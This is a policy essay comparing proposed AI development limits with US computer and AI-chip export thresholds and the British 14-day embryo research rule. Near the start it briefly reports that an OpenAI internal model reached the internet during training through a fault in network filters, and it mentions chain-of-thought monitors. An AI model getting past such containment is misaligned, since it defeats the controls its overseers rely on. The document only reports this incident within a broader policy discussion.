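The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not name a first limit or say when it would take effect. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits that would rise as safety improves. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that they too did not specify a number, deadline or arbiter, or give government a role. In May 2023, they had already proposed a yearly cap on the most powerful AI.

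OpenAI has a commercial reason to want a common limit. In September 2026, one of its internal models connected to the internet during training because of a fault in the network filters. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later. Altman and Brockman say the pause made it less competitive. Under a shared limit, other companies would slow down too, but only those that accepted it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open models would accept one.

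An agreement could also be illegal. In September, Altman, Amodei and other AI leaders called for a slowdown. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to restrict improvements to their products. An explicit agreement on the permitted loss would give such plaintiffs something clearer to challenge, unless a government required it or protected the companies from competition law.

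If the companies did agree, the milestone for crossing each limit would matter as much as where the limit is set. Nobody knows how long it will take to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, so companies waiting at the limit would face the same open-ended pause that Anthropic promised in 2023 and gave up in 2026. They would then have a strong incentive to declare the milestone met. Pachocki wants the milestones to be concrete, which would help, but he has not proposed who would decide when a company has reached one.

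## American export limits on computer performance since the 1990s

For more than thirty years, US law has limited how fast a computer or chip American companies may sell to certain countries without a licence. Between February 1994 and March 2002, the government raised the main limit from 195 million operations a second to 190 billion, nearly a thousandfold. In 2006 it replaced the unit for measuring performance. Since October 2022 it has set new limits for AI chips, and has since both tightened and relaxed them.

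### The limits from 1992 to 2006

Fast computers help governments design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines, and break codes. The Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to decide which ones needed an export licence. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the department's Bureau of Export Administration, sets out the method, which is to find how fast each processor does arithmetic, adjust for the length of the numbers it handles, and combine the results for the whole machine. The rating measures speed rather than total computation, so a slower computer could often do the same calculation if its owner waited longer.

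From January 1996 the limit depended on which of four tiers the buyer's country was in. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, had no limit. Tier 2 covered countries that posed little risk, such as South Korea. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

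| Announced | Tier 2 (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 3, military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in 1992 | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| September 1993, settled February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
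| January 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | No limit | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

The first two rows predate the tiers and give the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer, though many slower machines also needed licences. The February 2000 figures come from the Arms Control Association. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives 30,000 for tier 2, but the Commerce Department's next rule confirms 33,000.

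The civilian limit for tier 3 stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold over the next two and a half years.

### Why the government kept raising the number

Ordinary computers kept reaching the export limit. In 1993 the fastest machine that companies could sell abroad without a licence was a home computer with an Intel 486 chip, which cost about $1,000. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reports that computer companies lobbied the administration for six weeks. A lobbyist warned that tens of thousands of new advanced computers would ship later that year and flood the Commerce Department with licence applications. President Clinton then raised the general licensing limit from 12.5 to 194 MTOPS and proposed 2,000 for supercomputers, the figures the companies had asked for. Japan, the other big maker of supercomputers, would accept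 only 1,500, so the United States settled for that.

By 1999 the government had stopped trying to identify the level of performance at which a computer became dangerous. According to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between computers that were useful to a military and those that were not. The administration therefore asked which computers were too common to control, and promised to ask again every six months.

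The new limits closely followed manufacturers' sales plans. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, shows that the administration had set its tier 3 limits at 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS. Those limits were just above the expected speeds of Intel's forthcoming machines with four and eight processors, about 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS. In August 2000 the administration chose a limit of 28,000 because it expected a machine of 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips. By 2004, McLoughlin and Fergusson write, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Five years earlier, the faster ones would have needed a licence for export to any buyer in China.

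Foreign competition was a weaker reason for loosening the limits than the companies suggested. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and machines built in Russia, China and India were thought to be limited. Much of the "widely available" computing power was American. The government let companies sell civilian buyers in China and Russia individual processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS and most of the other parts of a four- or eight-processor machine. It then argued that it could not stop those buyers from assembling one.

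A buyer could also link many small computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. In 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system "ineffective" because such clusters could exceed the limit for a single machine, which was then 28,000 MTOPS. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs by hand, so a cluster was a poorer substitute for a supercomputer than its MTOPS rating implied.

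In January 2001 the administration cited clusters when it raised the limit to 85,000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). By then the administration had concluded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", according to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*. Clinton kept the limit only because a 1997 law required one, and he advised his successor to seek the law's repeal. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal.

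### What the auditors found

GAO objected to the way the government justified nearly every increase. The government based the 1996 limits on a Stanford University study, which concluded that exports of computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that exports of those rated at 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence for either conclusion. The study was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with faster computers, but it did not, because the government had not collected the data. The Defense Department made no threat assessment of its own, and officials could not explain why they had chosen a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers.

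The 1997 law required the President to report to Congress before raising the limit for tier 3 countries. The report had to cover whether other countries already supplied such computers, all their potential military uses, and how those uses would affect American security. The July 1999 report left out the effect on security and discussed the economic importance of the computer industry instead. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, although a government-commissioned study had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on computers between the old limit and the new one.

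GAO's later reviews were also critical. In *Export Controls* (2001), GAO judged that the administration had not adequately justified raising the limit to 85,000 or properly examined other ways to control computing. In *Export Controls* (2002), it warned that raising the limit to 190,000 would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build themselves. In 2006, GAO found that the President's report on the new unit did not fully meet the law's requirements either.

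The auditors showed that the government didn't know how much security it was giving up, but not that the increases did much harm. The 172 uses were programs that people ran on fast computers, and some would have run on slower ones. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS computer. A 1998 Energy Department study concluded that a country building its first, simple nuclear weapons would need only personal computers, but that faster machines could help China considerably, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

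The 1996 rules saved the American government a lot of work, as the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. The rules also left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

### A new unit in 2006

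The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the Commerce Department dropped MTOPS. The old formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors had become good at so they could handle pictures and sound, and it could therefore overstate their usefulness for scientific work by a factor of two. It also arguably underrated vector supercomputers, which mattered more to weapons designers. These are specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

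The new measure counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long and gives vector processors three times the weight of others:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

A vector machine reaches the limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a machine made of ordinary processors reaches it at 2.5 trillion. The department chose the number partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The change of unit let it lift controls on such machines while keeping them on specialised ones. The revisions continued despite the better measurement, and the government raised the new limit in 2016.

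### AI chips since October 2022

AI training mostly uses 16-bit or shorter numbers, which the 2006 measure ignores. When the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, it used a different score:

score = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). The Commerce Department set the limit just below that, at 4,800, but a chip needed an export licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so officials expected chips with slower connections to be less useful for training.

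Within weeks, Nvidia was offering China the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same to the faster H100 and called the result the H800.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
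| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence possible case by case since January 2026 |

The H800 scored more than three times the 2022 rule's performance threshold, but it was still legal to export because its connections to other chips were slow. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers wrote software to work around the slow connections, so the rule made training harder but did not prevent it.

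In October 2023 the department dropped the test of connection speed. A chip now needed an export licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and packed enough performance into each square millimetre. The second rule was meant to stop companies from selling a powerful chip as several small ones for the buyer to link together. Clusters had earlier posed the same problem. For many less dense chips, a further band of controls began at 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 to score 2,368. The H20 was much slower at training than the H100 but had faster memory, which suited it to running finished models.

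The government next changed which chips companies could sell without changing the 4,800 limit. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and in July it said it would grant one. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case approval for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed, so scoring above 4,800 no longer means almost certain refusal.

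Nvidia argued that the export restrictions cost American companies sales and encouraged China to develop its own chips. Computer companies had made much the same argument about their foreign rivals in 1993. Nobody claimed that the H200 was too common to control, which was the argument that had led to higher limits in the 1990s.

### Remote access

A Chinese company can train on chips without importing them by renting computing from a data centre in another country, and the limits on sales to China did not prevent this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if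 it loses access to such data centres entirely.

Limits on who may use exported computers are older than cloud computing. The January 2001 rule that raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS also barred citizens of seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using the exported computers "either physically or computationally". The new rule instead depends on how much computing a data centre supplies and to whom, so regulators must look at customers as well as shipments. It also tightens the controls again, ten months after the government opened the way for H200 exports.

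### Selling hardware and training a system

Export limits restrict foreign buyers. American laboratories could always buy the fastest computer available, and the rules since 2022 have not limited how many chips OpenAI or Anthropic may use. Export controls therefore offer no example of a country setting a fixed limit on its own developers' computing. The main domestic opponents of the limits were manufacturers that wanted more sales. A training ceiling would also face opposition from developers, their customers and perhaps the armed forces, who would all lose something more valuable than an export market.

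Clusters got around the 1990s limits because the law rated each machine separately. A training ceiling covers the whole run, so a run that exceeds it is still illegal when spread over a thousand small machines, though it is harder to detect.

The argument for raising an export limit also applies poorly to limits on AI training. If China can build an equivalent computer from parts, refusing to sell it one achieves little and loses the seller money. But if the hardware for a dangerous training run becomes cheap and common, the run is no less dangerous and more people can attempt it, which is a reason to lower the training limit or improve enforcement.

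The American government raised its limits even though it acknowledged in its own reports that computers just above each old limit had military uses. It did so because it did not think it could control machines that manufacturers were about to sell by the tens of thousands. If the computing needed for a dangerous AI system became that common, a government might well raise its limit on AI training for the same reason, even though the danger had grown.

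The chip rules show that a government can also tighten a computing limit, at least when the limit targets a rival and a few companies make nearly all the chips. But the government took a year to close the gap Nvidia found in the 2022 rule, and a limit on training could become several times weaker in that time.

The 1997 law shows that a limit can be raised without the full review that the law requires. Congress required the President to analyse the security effects of each increase and gave itself time to object. Auditors found that the reports were repeatedly incomplete, but the increases still took effect.

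## The 14-day limit on human embryo research

American officials raised their export limits each time ordinary computers reached them. The British limit on human embryo research has lasted much better. Since 1990, British law has banned growing a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and many other countries have the same limit. For 26 years it made no practical difference, because embryos in the laboratory died long before day 14. In 2016 two teams grew embryos almost to the limit and stopped because of it. The limit was still 14 days in December 2026, though Britain's regulator now wants to double it to 28.

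### What happens around day 14

A fertilised egg divides repeatedly, and after five or six days it is a hollow ball of one or two hundred cells, called a blastocyst. Fertility clinics usually transfer an embryo to the womb at about this stage. Over the next week or so, the embryo burrows into the womb's lining. Many of its cells form the placenta and the membranes around the fetus. The cells that will become the body lie in a flat disc two layers thick.

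Around day 14 or 15, a groove called the primitive streak appears along part of the disc. Cells move through it and spread out into three layers. One layer later gives rise to the skin and nervous system, another to muscle, bone and blood, and the third to the gut and lungs. The streak also fixes which end will be the head and which side will be the left.

Until about this time, the disc can split and produce identical twins. Once a single streak has formed, one body is developing, and a late or incomplete split produces conjoined twins. Philosophers call this change individuation. Before it, nobody can tell whether an embryo will become one person or two. The embryo also has no nerve cells yet, so it can't feel anything.

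### Why the Warnock committee chose a number

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the new techniques. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the committee asked how it is right to treat an embryo, rather than when life or personhood begins. It concluded that embryos deserve some legal protection, but not absolute protection, so it needed to set a point at which research had to stop. It gave two reasons for stopping early: an embryo must never be able to feel pain, and individuation makes a difference.

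These reasons didn't determine a limit of exactly 14 days. An American government board had already proposed 14 days in 1979, because an embryo has normally finished implanting by day 14. In evidence to Warnock, the British Medical Association also favoured 14 days, while the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17, when the nervous system begins to form. Other bodies preferred to set the limit at the end of implantation.

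| Days after fertilisation (approximate) | What happens | Place in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | The embryo is a blastocyst | The longest that laboratories could keep one alive in the 1980s |
| 7–14 | It implants in the womb | The American board chose the end of this stage |
| 14–15 | The primitive streak appears and twinning ends | The Warnock committee's choice |
| 17 | The nervous system begins to form | The Royal College's suggestion |
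| 22 | The heart starts to beat | Within the period that researchers now want to study |
| 28 | The tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes | The British regulator's proposed limit |

The committee set a limit in days instead of only telling researchers to stop at the primitive streak. Embryos develop at different speeds, so a rule based on the streak alone would have required someone to examine each embryo and judge whether the streak had appeared. In practice that would have been the researcher, who might have wanted to continue for another day. Warnock defended the number by saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." An inspector who knows no embryology can check compliance by comparing two dates in a logbook.

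BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* reports that Warnock freely admitted the number was arbitrary, though the committee did not draw it "out of a hat". A limit of 13 or 15 days would have served the same purposes, but a limit of 60 days would have allowed research long after individuation and after the nervous system had begun to form. A voting age of 18 is arbitrary in much the same way. The committee also made clear that an embryo does not suddenly acquire moral status on day 14.

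Three of the committee's 16 members opposed any research on embryos. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee approved creating them by only nine votes to seven.

### How the number became law

Parliament took six years to act on the Warnock Report of 1984, and for a while the opponents of embryo research seemed likely to win. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for the second reading of Enoch Powell's bill to ban the research. The bill failed only because it ran out of time. Scientists and patients then founded a campaign called Progress, whose successor, the Progress Educational Trust (PET), still supports embryo research. In April 1990, a few days before the decisive vote, Robert Winston's team in London reported pregnancies from embryos it had tested for inherited disease.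 The Commons voted 364 to 193 to let research continue on embryos up to 14 days old.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 requires researchers to stop when the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. The streak is the biological reason for the 14-day limit. Time in a freezer doesn't count, so if a clinic froze a spare embryo on day 5, researchers who thaw it have nine days left. Every project needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which inspects laboratories and their records. Keeping an embryo without a licence is a crime.

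Spain wrote the 14-day limit into law in 1988, and Sweden did so in 1991. Australia, Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands followed in the early 2000s. China, India and Japan adopted the same limit in official guidelines. By 2016 at least a dozen countries had it in law. Germany instead banned research on embryos altogether.

The United States never made the 14-day limit law, although a US official body was the first to propose it. Kheriaty writes in *On Embryo-Destructive Research* that the 1979 board's charter expired before the board had approved any projects. Federal rules still required the board's approval, so for more than a decade no project could get federal money. Congress lifted that requirement in 1993, but in 1996 it banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year since. Kheriaty opposes such research, but its supporters give the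 same account. Privately funded American scientists have kept to 14 days because their professional guidelines set that limit.

### Twenty-six years without a test

In 1990, laboratories could keep embryos alive for only five or six days, so the 14-day limit gave scientists legal protection for all the embryo research they could do. Opponents got a criminal law with a clear stopping point, though many still thought all such research was wrong. Members of Parliament who were unsure could vote for research without deciding what an embryo is.

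The settlement was strong enough that Parliament kept the 14-day limit through two fiercely controversial changes to the rules on embryo research. In 2001 it allowed research for new purposes, including the study of stem cells and serious disease. In 2008 it allowed scientists to create embryos that combine human and animal material. The limit applied to the newly permitted research in both cases.

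*Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, calls the rule a notable success and credits its clarity, its stability and the public trust it fostered. All three probably helped. But scientists had no reason to want a different limit before 2016, so we can't tell from those years whether clarity and trust would have been enough to preserve the rule if scientists had wanted to change it.

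### The experiments of 2016

Embryos in the laboratory usually died at about the age when they would have implanted. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's team at the University of Cambridge kept mouse embryos alive past this age by growing them in a richer fluid and letting them attach to the bottom of the dish as they would to a womb. In 2016 her team and Ali Brivanlou's at Rockefeller University in New York both reported that the method worked with human embryos.

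The experiments showed that a human embryo can organise itself for several days after implantation without signals from a mother's body. The cells that would form the body separated from those that would support it, and a cavity opened among them. According to most accounts, the teams kept embryos alive to days 12 and 13, though the Nuffield Council on Bioethics gives day 14. Both teams then ended the experiments because of the 14-day rule.

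The New York decision is the better evidence that a limit can hold without a law behind it. The Cambridge team would have broken the law by continuing, but the Rockefeller team faced no national law, only guidelines, and it stopped too. This wasn't pure self-restraint, since journals and funders might have punished a breach. Still, the 14-day limit held without a statute the first time anyone had a reason to cross it.

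Nobody has shown that human embryos would survive past day 14 in a dish, because nobody has openly tried. Experiments on monkey embryos suggest that some would. Two Chinese teams kept monkey embryos alive to day 20 in 2019, and other teams reached day 25 in 2023, although most of the embryos died before then. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks that culturing human embryos past day 14 has probably been possible for almost ten years.

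### Proposals to change the rule

Calls for a longer limit began within days of the 2016 results. BioEdge reported that the philosopher John Harris wanted to extend the limit to 21 days and thought the original rule rested on outmoded values. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes a collection of views on legal limit* describes a workshop that the Council held in response. The Council, an independent body that advises on medical ethics, concluded in 2017 that there was no good reason yet to expect rapid progress from growing embryos for longer.

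The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists, journals and funders follow, was the first body to change its position. In 2016 it still listed growing embryos beyond 14 days among the things that nobody should do. In May 2021 it took this off the list without setting a new limit, and called for public discussion in each country. If the public broadly supported growing embryos for longer and national law allowed it, a specialised committee could consider each project, check whether its aims required more than 14 days, and keep the number of embryos as low as possible. A 2025 revision dealt with embryo models, which are structures that researchers grow from stem cells, and left this advice unchanged.

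The change had little immediate effect in countries where the 14-day limit was law. A British scientist who grew an embryo past 14 days would still commit a crime, even with the society's approval. The change mattered more in countries like the United States, where the limit had rested mostly on guidelines.

Official advisers have favoured a longer fixed limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in 2023, and the HFEA did so in late 2024. PET (2024) reports that under the HFEA's plan, researchers would apply project by project for permission to go beyond day 14, and none could go beyond day 28. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, confirmed that Parliament would also have to remove or rewrite the reference to the primitive streak. Otherwise researchers would still have to stop every experiment when the streak appears, at about day 15. In its own statement, the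 HFEA said that longer culture was "increasingly possible" and that embryos would keep their special status.

In July 2025 Alejandro De Los Angeles, Nissim Benvenisty, Hongkui Deng and others published a road map in Nature for extending the limit to 28 days. They argued that the rule now blocks research that could transform the field. Both a regulator and scientists it regulates are asking for 28 days, which gives the proposal more weight than a request from scientists alone.

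### What members of the public thought

Both the British regulator and the stem cell society have said that public support matters. The main evidence comes from a 2023 dialogue funded by the government's Sciencewise programme and the Human Developmental Biology Initiative. About 70 people took part and, according to Science Focus, spent 15 hours on the subject and met scientists, ethicists, policymakers and people who had been through IVF. Most supported some extension or modification of the rule, as long as the new law was strict and treated embryos with respect. PET reports that their reasons included better success rates for IVF, fewer repeated miscarriages and a better understanding of serious illness.

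Seventy people can't represent a country, and the initiative that helped pay for the dialogue is a group of scientists who study human development. The dialogue had an advantage over an opinion poll, because few people have a settled view on the 14-day limit until somebody explains it. But the participants heard at length about benefits that nobody has yet obtained, and they may have been more favourable to a longer limit than people who follow the subject through headlines. The HFEA nevertheless cited public support when it recommended a 28-day limit.

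The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' current review includes a larger exercise. *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes workshops, interviews and drop-in sessions with about 200 people, chosen partly to reach groups that medical research tends to miss. These were followed by a Citizens' Summit of 100 to 110 people drawn from a random national panel. Summit participants heard evidence and discussed whether to keep, amend or remove the rule. The organisers chose not to hold a vote, so the exercise will show participants' reasons and priorities but not what percentage favour 28 days.

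*14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2026) records that, by April 2026, similar values and principles were emerging from the two parts of the dialogue. The oversight group asked for the report to include the views of people who wanted a lower limit or no limit. The Council planned to publish its conclusions in the summer of 2026 but moved the date to the autumn. It does not appear to have published them by early December. The Council says it will set out the options and their implications for the government and will not campaign for any of them.

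### The law in December 2026

British ministers have shown little interest in changing the 14-day limit. In July 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked about the HFEA's recommendation, and the health minister, Baroness Merron, replied that the department had "no current plans" to extend the limit (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). When the Lords debated fertility law on 4 June 2026, the government declined to reform the 1990 Act in the current session because it had too little parliamentary time (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

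Even the HFEA's briefing for members, *House of Lords debate* (2026), did not mention the 14-day limit. In it, the HFEA asked for powers to protect patients, regulate online clinics and fine those that break the rules. More than 52,000 patients a year have IVF in Britain, and some had recently lost access to their treatment when an online clinic closed. Only a few laboratories would use an extra fortnight of embryo culture. A government with time for one small bill would probably deal with the clinics first.

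The Dutch parliament voted to loosen its rules on embryo research but kept the 14-day limit. On 10 November 2026 the Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, which Dutch law had forbidden. Scientists had been allowed to use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which are already too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that scientists may keep the new embryos for at most 14 days and may not implant them. A national committee must approve each project, according to Infostart's *A holland parlament jóváhagyta az emberi embriók kutatási célú létrehozását* (2026). The Blaze's *The Netherlands may soon create human beings* (2026) reports that the law was still awaiting royal assent on 1 December.

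Dutch legislators therefore allowed a practice that many people consider more serious than research past day 14, and that seven of the 16 members of Warnock's committee had opposed. Yet they kept the 14-day limit, which their own Health Council had advised doubling three years earlier. The bill had a majority of three in the Senate, so its sponsors had no votes to lose over a second controversy. A firm 14-day limit may also have made the bill easier to defend.

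| Country | Limit in December 2026 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 14 days, or the primitive streak if earlier | Act of 1990 |
| Netherlands | 14 days | Embryo Act, unchanged by the new law |
| France | 14 days | Bioethics law of 2021 |
| Australia | 14 days | Act of 2002 |
| China, Japan | 14 days | Official guidelines |
| Switzerland | 7 days | Stem cell law |
| Germany | No research on embryos | Act of 1990 |
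| United States | No national limit, though some states ban the research | Professional guidelines |

France could be the next country to reconsider the limit. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses what the next update of the country's bioethics law might mean for such research.

### The case for 28 days

Scientists call the period from day 14 to about day 28 the "black box" of human development. They must destroy laboratory embryos by day 14, and tissue donated after a miscarriage or termination becomes available only from about day 28. The heart and the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, form during those two weeks. Errors at this stage can cause heart defects or spina bifida. By studying this period, researchers hope to learn why many pregnancies fail early and how to make IVF safer.

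Embryo models and animals can each show part of what happens in this period. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics doubts that models will ever replace embryos, because researchers have to check the models against real embryos. Patients donate few embryos, and Sarah Norcross, PET's director, says that a longer limit would let researchers learn more from each one.

None of the medical benefits is certain. In a 2021 reply to the bioethicist Sophia McCully's case for a 28-day limit, Bruce Blackshaw and Daniel Rodger argued that an extension was premature because scientists had been able to study days 7 to 14 for only five years and still had much to learn about that period. An embryo also relies more and more on its mother's body after it implants, so one grown in a dish for four weeks may develop abnormally and give misleading results.

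The second worry is partly testable. Researchers could compare an embryo grown to day 28 in the laboratory with donated tissue of the same age, and a regulator could let a few projects advance several days at a time before allowing more. The first worry was stronger in 2021 than it is now. Researchers have had ten years to study days 7 to 14, and the HFEA, which reviews every British application, thinks the limit should now be extended.

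A harder problem for supporters of a 28-day limit is that it is consistent with only one of Warnock's two reasons, the concern about sentience. A 28-day embryo has the beginnings of a brain and spinal cord but nothing that could let it feel pain. The longer limit still conflicts with the concern about individuation, because an embryo can no longer split into twins after about day 14. Supporters therefore have to argue that individuation matters less than the committee thought, or that the benefits now outweigh it.

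The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had her own children after IVF, rejected that step in the June debate. She accepted that research between days 14 and 28 might lead to treatments, but she thought that individuation and identity mattered so much to an embryo's moral status that no research should continue past day 14.

Critics of the individuation argument point out that something able to split can still be one individual now. If someone cuts a flatworm in half, each half can grow into a whole worm, but there was still a single worm before the cut. An embryo on day 10 could likewise be one individual that might later become two. This weakens the case for day 14 as a moral boundary, but it doesn't show whether the limit should be earlier or later. Someone who opposes all embryo research can accept the flatworm argument and conclude that protection should start at fertilisation.

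What a person thinks of 28 days depends a good deal on why they think embryos matter:

- If an embryo has the same moral status as a child from conception, 14 days is already 14 too many, and a longer limit adds little to the wrong.
- If it has no more status than other human cells, as Harris has argued, either number needs some justification other than the embryo's own interests.
- If its status grows as it develops, research at day 28 needs a stronger reason than research at day 14, and the dispute is about whether the medical benefits are strong enough.
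- If its status comes from its potential to become a person, age matters less than whether anyone will ever place it in a womb, and the law forbids that for research embryos.
- If embryos matter because of what they mean to parents and to society, the limit is itself a way of showing respect, and how people would take a change is part of the question.

Religious traditions also differ about when an embryo gains full moral status. Some Christians hold that it deserves full protection from conception. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that in Jewish thought the fortieth day is an important point in development and full moral status comes only at birth. Day 14 and day 28 have no special significance in either view.

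### The case for keeping 14, and the case for no number

Supporters of the present limit can defend it without showing that day 14 is morally special. They can argue that a clear rule people have trusted for 36 years is valuable in itself, and that Parliament couldn't transfer that trust to a new limit by amending the Act. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* concludes more mildly from the same record that any change needs care.

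Reopening the Act would also be risky for scientists. Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, told the Lords that legislators might "pile in with restrictions". Opponents could use a bill to extend the limit to propose a shorter one, or a ban on creating embryos for research. The narrow Dutch vote suggests that such proposals could attract many supporters. Deech still wants reform, and suggested that Parliament let ministers extend the limit by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that needs much less parliamentary time than a new Act. This would make the first extension and any later ones easier.

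The stem cell society's approach sets no fixed number of days. Its supporters argue that projects can need different lengths of time. One team might answer its question on day 16, while another might have to follow the developing heart until day 25. Under a 28-day limit, the first team might keep its embryos longer than it needed to because the law allowed it. A committee could make each team justify each extra day.

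But without a maximum, the committee would have to decide how long embryos could be grown, and its members would probably include scientists from the same small field. Outsiders could no longer check compliance by counting days. They would have to read the committee's reasons and trust its judgement, which is what Warnock wanted to avoid. The HFEA's plan combines committee review of each project with a 28-day maximum. An inspector could still check the maximum with a calendar, but would have to look up each project's licence to know whether a particular embryo should have been destroyed on day 17 or day 24.

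### If a limit moves as soon as it binds

The objection to a 28-day limit that troubles people on both sides concerns scientists' commitment to limits more than embryology. For 26 years scientists praised the 14-day limit while it did not restrict their work, but as soon as it stopped an experiment, some of them asked for a longer one. To a sceptic, this suggests that they never saw it as a moral limit and would treat the next one the same way.

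Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston answered in Nature in 2016 that the rule was a tool of public policy, which allowed research while showing respect for people who object to it. They said it was never meant to mark the moment when an embryo acquires moral status, and the Warnock committee had said much the same. On this view, Parliament could change the number without contradicting any moral claim it made in 1990.

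The reply is historically accurate, but it doesn't fully remove the worry. The rule was also part of a political bargain, which reassured undecided legislators that research would stay within a fixed limit and gave scientists legal protection in return. If one side can reopen the terms when they become a burden, the other side has less reason to believe the next promise. Supporters of change can answer that the firmest opponents of embryo research never accepted the bargain. Many voted against it in 1990, and they would ban all embryo research today if they could.

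A second reply is that a moral judgement can change for good reasons. The committee weighed respect for embryos against the benefits of research. In 1984 nobody could do research on days 14 to 28, so forbidding it sacrificed no benefits. If such research could now prevent miscarriages or heart defects, the same weighing might favour allowing it. Similarly, a doctor can refuse a risky operation while it has no prospect of success, and perform it once it can save lives, without abandoning her principles.

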